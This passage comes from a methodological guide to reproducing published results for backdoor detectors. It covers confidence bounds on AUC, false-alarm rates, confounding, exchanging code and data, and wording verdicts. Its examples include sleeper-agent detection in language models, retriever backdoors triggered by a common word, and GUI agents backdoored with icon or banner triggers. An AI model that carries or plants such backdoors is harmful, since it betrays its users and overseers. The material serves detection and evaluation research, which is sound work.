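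The bound allows for, for example, a hypothetical detector that ranks 86% of triggered prompts above every clean prompt and the other 14% below all of them, perhaps because a certain wording hides the trigger. Its true AUC is 0.86. In a test with 20 triggered prompts, the chance that none of them has the problematic wording is 0.86²⁰, or about 5%, and the measured AUC would then be 1. Adding 2,000 clean prompts would not lower that chance, because only more triggered prompts can reveal the weakness. The bound therefore depends on the size of the smaller class, which here is the triggered prompts.

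Stronger assumptions give a higher bound. If the scores in both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, a perfect result with 20 cases per class puts the true AUC above about 0.97 instead of 0.86. With five per class, the bound rises from 0.55 to about 0.72. However, this assumption rules out the hidden group of failures in the example, and 20 cases are too few to check whether such a group exists. A reproducer who reports the higher figure should state the assumption beside it.

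*Confidence Intervals for the Area under the ROC Curve* (Cortes and Mohri) derives intervals for imperfect scores that also work for any distribution. Computing them requires only simple quantities such as the error rate and the number of cases in each class.

Choosing settings on the test set also weakens the bound. If someone tried *k* settings and reports one with a perfect score, the 0.05 in the formula becomes 0.05 ÷ *k*. With 20 cases per class and 32 layers tried, the lower bound falls from 0.86 to 0.72. The original bound still applies if the reproducer chooses the layer on other data.

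### Would the detector work in use?

Anyone who uses the detector has to set a threshold. The sepsis classifier had a perfect AUC, yet at its preset threshold of 0.5 it missed two of the 28 patients. The healthy volunteers scored at most 0.142 and the patients at least 0.419. A threshold of 0.3 would therefore have made no errors, but only someone who had already seen the test scores would have known to choose it.

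Suppose instead that a threshold fixed beforehand produces no false alarms on *n* clean cases. If the true false positive rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible:

| Clean cases without a false alarm | The false positive rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
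| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A handy approximation is 3 ÷ *n*, the "rule of three". It works equally well for missed triggers, with *n* as the number of triggered cases.

Anyone can avoid false alarms on a test set by placing the threshold just above the highest clean score. With 20 clean test cases, a new clean case has, on average, a 1 in 21 chance (about 4.8%) of exceeding that threshold. The limit of 13.9% still holds, because the chance that more than a share *p* of all clean cases score above the highest of *n* is also (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The limit fails if the evaluator also used the test cases to choose the layer or tune a second threshold.

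A detector with a high AUC can still miss most triggered prompts at low false positive rates, so its detection rate there needs to be measured separately. If 1% of clean prompts score above every triggered prompt and the other 99% score below all of them, the AUC is 0.99. But at any threshold that keeps the false positive rate to 0.5%, the detector catches no triggered prompts.

How low the rate has to be depends on how rare triggers are. Take a hypothetical detector that catches 95% of triggered inputs and flags 0.5% of clean ones, in a system where one input in 10,000 contains a trigger. Among a million inputs, the counts would be:

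| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered inputs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean inputs | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |

About 5,095 alarms include 95 correct ones, so the precision is just under 2%. In a test with equal numbers of triggered and clean inputs, the same detector would have a precision of 99.5%. For half of the alarms to be correct in use, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. A test would need about 31,500 clean inputs with no false alarms to support a rate that low.

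Results from Kolev and colleagues show how precision can mislead. In a harder test, they compared 242 sepsis patients with 75 intensive-care patients who had no infection. Their classifiers flagged 98.8% of the sepsis patients, but also 70 of the 75 others. Of the patients flagged, 77.4% had sepsis, barely more than the 76.3% of all patients in the test who had it. In a hospital where 10% of such patients have sepsis, the same rates would give a precision of about 10.5%, compared with 10% from flagging everyone.

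### Counting independent cases

In all these formulas, *n* is the number of independent units, which is often much smaller than the number of rows in the results file. Suppose a reproducer puts each of 20 clean prompts into 50 templates, and the detector flags none of the 1,000 versions. If the versions were independent, the upper limit on the false positive rate would be 0.3%. If the detector treats all versions of a prompt alike, the test contains only 20 independent cases and the upper limit is 13.9%.

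Most tests lie between these extremes. A common approximation for the effective number of cases is

*N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *N* is the number of rows, *m* the number of rows per prompt and *ρ* the correlation between results for the same prompt. In this example, a correlation of 0.1 gives about 169 effective cases and a correlation of 0.5 gives 39. But a test without errors offers no way to estimate the correlation between errors. The safe choice is to count prompts.

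If some errors occur, the bootstrap works as long as it resamples whole units. Li and colleagues therefore resampled their 20 test trajectories rather than individual steps. The false positive rate was 0.5%, with an interval from 0 to 2.3%, at a threshold that caught 95% of the banner attacks.

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* reports "zero false positives" for a detector that compares a model's responses with its normal ones. For each of five prompts, the researchers collected four responses with the trigger and four without it, so the test included 20 safe responses. If these were independent, the false positive rate could still be 13.9%. If each prompt counts as one observation, *n* is 5, and up to 45% of prompts could produce at least one false alarm in four responses.

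The researchers also chose both of the detector's thresholds to maximise its F1-score, which combines precision and recall, and they don't mention testing it on separate responses. Their printed counts cover 17 safe and 23 triggered responses instead of 20 of each. The stated recall of 85% suggests that they swapped two numbers and that the detector flagged 17 of the 20 triggered responses and none of the 20 safe ones. They acknowledge that the test was small and call for more than 1,000 samples. Those samples should come from many prompts, because 1,000 responses to the same five prompts would leave the limit at 45%.

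A benign prompt and its triggered copy share most of their text, so their scores are not independent. If a detector perfectly separates 20 benign prompts from their 20 triggered copies, each triggered copy scores higher than its own benign version. These 20 independent comparisons put a lower bound of 86% on the true share of prompts for which this happens. The AUC, however, compares triggered and benign versions of different prompts. To make those comparisons independent, each base prompt can be used only once, so the triggered copies of ten prompts are paired with the benign versions of the other ten. That makes *n* 10 and the lower bound on the AUC 0.74. With 40 base prompts, the bound would be 0.86.

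Luck is also a little more plausible as an explanation when the copies are matched. If the trigger had no effect, either copy in a pair would be equally likely to score higher, so the chance of perfect separation could be as high as 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, instead of 1 in 138 billion.

This matters for the larger model that Li and colleagues tested, where the AUC was 1.000 on eight trajectories. Each trajectory supplied both clean and attacked steps, so there are only four pairs with no trajectory in common, and the lower bound is 0.47. Eight trajectories are too few for this method to show how good the probe is, so a bound below 0.5 doesn't mean that the probe is useless.

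A test can also have plenty of independent cases but few positives. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) studied backdoors in retrievers, programs that find documents for a language model to read. The trigger was the ordinary word "author". One of the paper's two detection sets has 1,000 questions, but only eight contain the word. Even if a detector ranked all eight above the other 992, the lower bound on its AUC would be 0.69. Moving one of the eight to the middle of the negatives would lower the AUC from 1 to 0.94.

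The researchers repeated the detection runs with up to 200 random seeds. This shows how much a detector's result depends on the seed, but every run uses the same eight positives. Counting them as 1,600 positives would raise the lower bound to 0.998, even though no new questions were tested. The researchers state that their standard deviations are not confidence intervals over questions. Their second set has 30 positives, enough for a lower bound of 0.90.

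Both sets have the same proportion of questions with the trigger as the source data. This is realistic, but inefficient for measuring the AUC. The true AUC does not depend on the ratio of positives to negatives, so someone reproducing the result can add more questions with the trigger and use the natural proportion only when calculating precision.

Kolev and colleagues repeated their whole procedure on 200 resampled versions of the training data, and the AUC was exactly 1 in 199 of them. The perfect score therefore does not depend on a lucky training sample, but all 200 classifiers were tested on the same 53 people, so the lower bound remains 0.887.

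The right unit to count also depends on the claim. STRIP's perfect separation of 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images gives a lower bound of 0.9985 on the AUC for new images on the same model. For a claim about other backdoored models, the experiment is one success in one attempt, so *n* is 1 and the same reasoning shows only that the detector would work on at least 5% of such models.

### More cases do not repair a confounded test

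None of these bounds can detect confounding, where the classes differ in some way besides the one that matters. The sepsis patients were 62.7 years old on average and 32% were women, while the healthy volunteers averaged 44.5 years and 80% were women. Age and sex separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.884 without any blood test.

When Kolev and colleagues used the same procedure to distinguish sepsis patients from the intensive-care patients without infection, who were similar in age and sex, the AUC was 0.730. This is consistent with the lower bound of 0.887, which applies only to distinguishing septic patients from healthy volunteers like those in the test. Doctors rarely need help telling those two groups apart. Similarly, a perfect score at distinguishing triggered prompts from short everyday prompts gives no lower bound on the AUC for distinguishing triggered prompts from prompts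 that contain other rare words.

A larger test can make a misleading result look more certain. If Li and colleagues had tested their metadata baseline on 20,000 independent text attacks and 20,000 clean prompts, its perfect score would have had a lower bound of 0.9998, but the baseline would still have measured only length. A reproducer with a limited budget should therefore run the blind baselines and matched controls before paying for more test cases.

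## Finding what the score depends on and wording the verdict

Controls and confidence bounds show how strong the evidence from a score is, but they don't explain why a reproduction gives an AUC of 0.73 when the paper reports 0.99. A reproducer who wrote new code and rebuilt the data has changed many things at once, and any of them could have caused the gap. Changing them back one at a time usually reveals the cause.

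### Exchanging code and data

In this constructed example, the reproducer has the authors' code and data as well as their own, and runs all four combinations on the same backdoored model:

| AUC (constructed) | Original data | Rebuilt data |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Own code | 0.98 | 0.73 |

Replacing the code lowers the AUC by 0.01 on either data set, and replacing the data lowers it by 0.25 with either version of the code. The data therefore account for almost all of the gap, and the reproducer can stop looking for bugs in the new detector code.

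These four numbers do not show which data set is the fairer test. The rebuilt data may be harder because they lack a shortcut that the original data contained, or because the reproducer made a mistake. Further checks on both data sets can settle this. Each row below shows one possible result.

| Check (constructed) | Original data | Rebuilt data | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 98% | 55% | Many rebuilt triggers do not work, so the original test is fairer |
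| AUC of a baseline that sees only prompt length | 0.98 | 0.52 | Length gives the classes away in the original test, so the rebuilt test is fairer |
| Share of negatives that contain rare words | 5% | 60% | Both tests are sound, but they measure different things |

In the last case, the relevant test depends on the paper's claim. It is reasonable to test a detector for everyday conversation on text with few rare words, but a detector for programming questions will process them constantly.

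The reproducer can narrow the search further by replacing only the negatives or only the positives. If the original positives and the rebuilt negatives give an AUC of 0.74, the negatives are probably responsible. A high AUC from such a mixture is harder to interpret, because each class now comes from a different source and the detector may be telling the sources apart.

Sometimes the cause lies in a combination of code and data:

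| AUC (constructed) | Original data | Rebuilt data |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Own code | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Here the original code fails only on the rebuilt files, perhaps because it relies on their format or order. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (Lu and Yan, 2026) reports an error of this kind in UB-GOLD, a benchmark for detectors of unusual graphs, such as unusual molecules. The code treats the class that appears second in the training file as "normal" and trains on it. Two of the files begin with an inactive molecule, so the code trained on the active molecules, which count as anomalies in the test. If those files had begun with an active molecule, the same code would have worked correctly.

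The backdoored model is a third part to exchange. The simplest approach is to use the authors' model for all four combinations, then repeat one with a newly trained model. If the authors cannot share their data, they may be willing to run the reproducer's code on it and send back the scores.

### Narrowing the gap to one step

Once the exchange has pointed to the code or the data, the reproducer can restore individual steps. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *IDEA* when an experiment went wrong. They were testing a backdoor detector for GUI agents, which are AI models that operate a phone or computer by choosing actions from screenshots. They had planted a backdoor in an agent, but the agent did not follow the trigger on any of 1,000 triggered screenshots. Its success rate on clean steps was 60.1%, compared with 89.6% in an earlier check.

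The script that collected the data had skipped resizing the screenshots. If Kou and colleagues had overlooked this and counted all 1,000 cases as positives, their detector would have caught only 73 of them, and they might have blamed the detector.

Before repeating the collection, the researchers wrote down that they would restore the resizing and change nothing else. They would look at the detector's scores only if the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on at least 500 steps, report both collections whatever happened, and make no third attempt. In the second collection, the agent followed the trigger on 989 of the 1,000 screenshots. The detector caught 97.5% of those, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. Since only the resizing had changed, it explains the difference between the two collections. The rules also prevented the researchers from repeating the collection until the detector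 did well.

A paper can also omit a single step in its code that raises the scores. UB-GOLD discloses that the detectors' settings were tuned using test results, but not that the code also keeps the saved version of each model with the highest test AUC. Lu and Yan changed only this rule for 12 detectors on nine datasets, using the last version from the same training run instead. The benchmark's rule raised the average AUC by 0.051 (95% interval 0.040 to 0.062). A reproducer who followed the paper and used the last version could therefore fall well short of the published scores without making a mistake.

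They then chose the version on one half of the test graphs and measured the AUC on the other half. About half of the gain came from choosing the version and reporting its AUC on the same graphs. Eight of the 14 other code bases they examined also used test labels to choose a saved version or settings.

Removing a step can have side effects. In UB-GOLD, the test evaluations during training use the same random-number generator as the training. Deleting an evaluation could therefore change the final model, even though the evaluation does not update any weights. Repeating the run with several seeds shows whether a difference is larger than such effects.

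Sometimes the reproducer can locate a gap but not explain it. *The Decomposition Is the Fingerprint* (2026) describes a method for recognising related "skills", which are packaged instructions for AI agents. It reports an AUC of 0.974 from an original run and traces the gap between that run and a later one to one component, the score for program code. There is no record of how the original run preprocessed that code, so preprocessing is a plausible cause that nobody can now confirm.

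A reproduction that agrees too well also needs checking. If a newly trained model gives the published AUC to four decimal places, the script may have loaded the original saved model or scores. The reproducer can change the seed and see whether the individual scores change. Checking only the AUC is not enough, because a detector that separates the classes perfectly has an AUC of exactly 1 even when its individual scores change.

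If all four combinations of code and data give 0.99, the result does not depend on a particular version of either. Both versions may still share a flaw, as Velox and PIDSMAKER did.

### Varying one condition at a time

After explaining any gap, the reproducer can find out how far the result extends by changing one condition and keeping the rest fixed. This is difficult because changing one condition often alters another.

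| Condition to vary | What may change with it |
|---|---|
| Seed | Nothing else, so the spread shows normal variation |
| Group of negatives | Length, format or source |
| Trigger type | The attack success rate |
| Poisoning rate | The attack success rate, and the number of training steps if poisoned copies enlarge the data |
| Dataset | The trigger's size relative to the image, and the number of classes |
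| Architecture | The layer that the detector reads, and the learning rate that suits the model |

It makes sense to vary the seed first. If five seeds give AUCs between 0.93 and 0.99, a drop from 0.98 to 0.95 on another dataset needs no special explanation.

The study of GUI agents shows how much a detector's score can depend on the trigger. Kou and colleagues planted five backdoors in copies of the same model, poisoning 10% of the training steps for each. Their detector, IDEA, changes the user's instruction and blurs parts of the screen to find out which of them controls the agent's action. They compared it with a simpler detector that measures how far the agent's activations are from those on clean steps. The detection rates below use thresholds intended to give a 1% false positive rate.

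| Trigger | Simple detector: AUC | Simple detector: caught | IDEA: AUC | IDEA: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icon in a corner, agent clicks a fixed point | 1.000 | 99.9% | 1.000 | 100.0% |
| Banner, agent clicks it | 1.000 | 99.9% | 1.000 | 100.0% |
| Icon in a corner, agent types a text | 1.000 | 100.0% | 1.000 | 99.9% |
| Faint pattern over the whole screen | 0.995 | 89.1% | 0.990 | 89.8% |
| Icon in a random place, agent clicks it | 0.989 | 53.2% | 0.991 | 96.2% |

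The simple detector's AUC never falls below 0.989, yet it misses almost half of the cases in the last row, where the trigger leaves the agent's activations close to normal. IDEA catches nearly all of those cases, although its AUC there is only 0.002 higher. Varying the trigger but recording only the AUC would have missed this difference, which is the most important one in the table.

Triggered and clean steps came from different recordings, which Kou and colleagues acknowledge as a possible confound. This could make all the scores too high, but it is less likely to explain the differences between the triggers, because it affects all five.

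The result here also depends on which clean steps are used as negatives. IDEA raised false alarms on 0.6% to 0.8% of all clean steps, but on 12.5% to 16.5% of those with the most unusual activations, which made up roughly 5% of clean steps. An operator whose agent often encounters unusual screens would see a false-alarm rate well above the average.

Changing only one condition can also give a misleading ranking of detectors. Kou and colleagues finalized IDEA's formula before testing it on two held-out agents. One had a new trigger, a noise pattern over the whole screen. The other used the randomly placed icon in a different, larger model, OS-Atlas-Base-7B. The table includes an earlier version of IDEA.

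| Detector | Caught, new trigger | Caught, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple detector | 99.8% | 30.1% |
| Earlier version of IDEA | 22.8% | 94.8% |
| IDEA | 97.5% | 88.3% |

Testing only the new trigger would lead to choosing the simple detector, which fails badly on the larger model. Testing only the larger model would lead to choosing the earlier version of IDEA, which fails badly on the new trigger. If time allows, a few combinations of conditions are also worth testing, starting with those the detector's users are likely to meet.

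### A survey of 183 defence papers

The broadest evidence that results depend on such conditions is the November 2025 survey by Abad and colleagues. They read 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. They then ran over 3,000 experiments. These covered five attacks, four model architectures, three image datasets and poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, plus runs without poison. They report 2,798 successful runs, which took more than 170 days of computing time.

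Some of the survey's figures are inconsistent between sections. The number of tested defences is 16 in the abstract but 15 in the introduction, possibly because the list of defences has 16 names in 15 rows. According to the introduction, over 73% of defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but according to the conclusion, 73% were tested *only* on those two datasets. The introduction's version fits better with the survey's finding that most defences were tested on three datasets.

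Most of the survey's experiments measured how often the attack still succeeded after the defence and how accurate the model remained on clean images. Only a small case study covered detectors for whole models. The survey is therefore good evidence that conditions matter, but it does not show how much an AUC would change.

The results depended heavily on the dataset, in ways that were hard to predict. Two defences, NAD and PDB, did well on handwritten digits, but on ImageNet-1K NAD severely damaged the models' accuracy and PDB did not finish in the time allowed. A defence that works on a hard dataset can also fail on an easier one. Metasift kept accuracy near 71% on ImageNet-1K and reduced attack success to below 1%, but it left models with only about 12% accuracy on the much smaller CIFAR-100.

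Results also depended on the network's architecture. On CIFAR-100, the Trap and Replace defence reduced average attack success to about 7% in DenseNet-121, but only to about 51% in ViT-B/16.

The results for different poisoning rates are harder to interpret. This table shows the average attack success that remained after three defences on CIFAR-100:

| Defence | 0.5% poison | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
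| Spectral Signatures | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% |
| Metasift | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% |
| Trap and Replace | 26.7% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 17.5% |

The first two defences seem to become much weaker as the poisoning rate rises, but more poison also tends to make a backdoor stronger, so attack success might have risen even without a defence. The mix of attacks probably changes too, because Narcissus cannot poison more than 1% of CIFAR-100 and so should be missing from the last two columns. A reproducer can avoid both problems by comparing the same attacks at every rate and also reporting their success without a defence.

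Consistency across datasets can be misleading too. Abad and colleagues calculated how far each defence's attack success rate typically lay from its average over the datasets. For example, rates of 10%, 20% and 60% average 30% and lie 20, 10 and 30 points from that average, which gives a score of 20. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB looked the most consistent because they had the lowest scores. However, the first two had reduced accuracy on ImageNet-1K to almost zero, and PDB had no results on that dataset.

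The researchers used each defence's default settings throughout. This treats all the defences alike, but they acknowledge that it probably underestimates some of them. A reproducer who moves a detector to a new dataset should say whether they retuned it. If it fails with the old settings, those settings do not transfer, but the method might still work with new ones.

Even with all conditions fixed, attack success fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences across ten repetitions of one BadNets experiment. Attackers who know how a detector works can also lower its score, but only about 58% of the surveyed defences had been tested against such attackers.

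### Matching the verdict to the evidence

The success criteria fixed beforehand determine whether the reproduced score matches the published one. The verdict should also explain what the match or mismatch means for the paper's claim. The sample sentences below are invented.

| Evidence | Verdict | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The backdoor works, the AUC meets the criteria, and neither blind baselines, matched controls nor clean models offer another explanation | Reproduced and supported by controls | "On five new models with the published trigger, the AUC was 0.97 to 0.99. It was near 0.5 on clean models and stayed above 0.95 against matched controls. This supports the claim for this trigger and architecture." |
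| The AUC meets the criteria, but a shortcut in the test accounts for it | Number reproduced but explained by the test | "We obtained the published AUC of 0.99, but it fell to 0.55 when we compared prompts of equal length. The original test is not evidence that the detector responds to the backdoor." |
| The AUC misses the criteria, and changing one thing closes the gap | Not reproduced, cause found | "We obtained 0.74 instead of 0.99 because our negatives included prompts with rare words. Without those prompts, the AUC was 0.98. The published figure holds for everyday prompts." |
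| The test was not valid, important details are missing, or several explanations remain | Undecided | "We obtained 0.81 instead of 0.99. The paper does not state the layer, and we could not get the original data, so we do not know whether the detector, the data or our code caused the difference." |

Even the most favourable verdict applies to only one trigger and one architecture, not to backdoors in general. Five successes out of five would still be compatible with a success rate of 55% on new models.

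How the report words a shortcut finding depends on which checks the reproducer ran. If the only evidence is that a length-based baseline performs as well as the detector, the report can say only that length might explain the score.

A result that is "not reproduced" may still be correct. If the mismatch comes from the reproducer's mistake, such as a missing resizing step, they should fix it and rerun the test before reaching a verdict. If it comes from a detail the paper left out, the original number may be sound, and the report should supply that detail.

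An undecided verdict is more useful if it names what would settle the question, such as the layer number or a list of the test prompts. Lu and Yan could not reproduce or verify the published results of every recent detector they tested, so they present their comparisons with those detectors as descriptive only.

Some claims are too vague for any verdict. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) recounts Nicholas Carlini's criticism that InstaHide's inventors called their method for training on private data "private" without defining the term, so no attack could prove them wrong. If a paper calls a detector "robust" without naming any attacks or error rates, a reproducer can judge the individual experiments but not that claim.

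If a paper makes several claims, the report should give a verdict on each. It should describe what the code does and leave out the authors' motives. For example, readers can check the sentence "The code selects the model with the highest test AUC", but the code alone isn't enough to prove an accusation such as "the authors inflated their results".

### What to publish

Readers cannot check a reproduction from the AUC and the verdict alone. The most useful addition is a file that lists the detector's score for every test case, along with the case's class, group of negatives, base item, model and seed. Readers can then check the AUC and its confidence interval. Gundersen and colleagues similarly saved every output of the methods they reproduced, not just the summary figures.

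*Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of attacks on industrial systems, is a good model for the rest. Its published material includes the source code, detector scores, random seeds, feature definitions and a register of the runs. The researchers fixed the configurations and main criteria before scoring the test data, and recorded a hash of each configuration, which is a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. The hash proves that the criteria came first only if someone else received it before the test or a public service recorded its date.

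A report on a backdoor detector should also include:

- the results of exchanging code and data, including combinations that nobody could run
- every difference from the original set-up, with the reason for it
- the attack success rate for each model
- failed runs and abandoned variants
- the criteria, and any departure from them

Kou and colleagues are unusually frank about the last two items. They list the formulas they tried and rejected. They also disclose that they had promised to stop trying new ones, but broke that promise after seeing the results and then found the formula they now recommend. They therefore don't treat the five original triggers as a blind test of it, so the two agents they held out matter a great deal.

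A report with many AUCs should include a table showing what each one measures. *The Decomposition Is the Fingerprint* has such a table, which lists the data and the source of the labels for every AUC. A note beside it attributes some near-perfect values to negatives that were trivial to separate, and recommends the detection rate at the working threshold instead.

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* invites reproducibility studies. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has a 2026 track for such studies that the journal has already accepted.

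### Giving the authors a chance to reply

The original authors should see the findings before publication. Schaeffer and colleagues, who propose a conference track for critiques of earlier papers, suggest that reviewers check whether the criticised authors know about the objections and have had a proper chance to respond.

This also protects the reproducer. Schaeffer and colleagues describe researchers who claimed that a defence called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" was not robust, but later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. The people who did the original work are often the most likely to notice such errors.

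Gundersen and colleagues chose not to contact the researchers whose studies they reproduced, because they thought the documentation should contain everything necessary. That rule is sensible for testing documentation, but someone who wants to know whether a detector works has good reason to contact the original researchers.

A specific question is easier to answer than a general complaint. In the first constructed example, the reproducer could write: "Your code gives 0.99 on your data and 0.74 on ours. Our negatives include prompts with rare words. Do yours?" The message should include the draft report, the code, the scores for every case and a date for the reply. Three or four weeks is reasonable for a short report, but the authors should get longer if they need to retrain models.

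If the authors point out a mistake, the reproducer should correct it, repeat the test under the original criteria and report both results. If they suggest a different layer or threshold, the reproducer should try it on new test cases, because the authors may have chosen it after seeing the scores in the draft. If the authors and the reproducer still disagree, the reproducer can quote the authors' reply next to the result it concerns. If the authors don't reply, the reproducer should report the date of the request and draw no conclusion from the silence.
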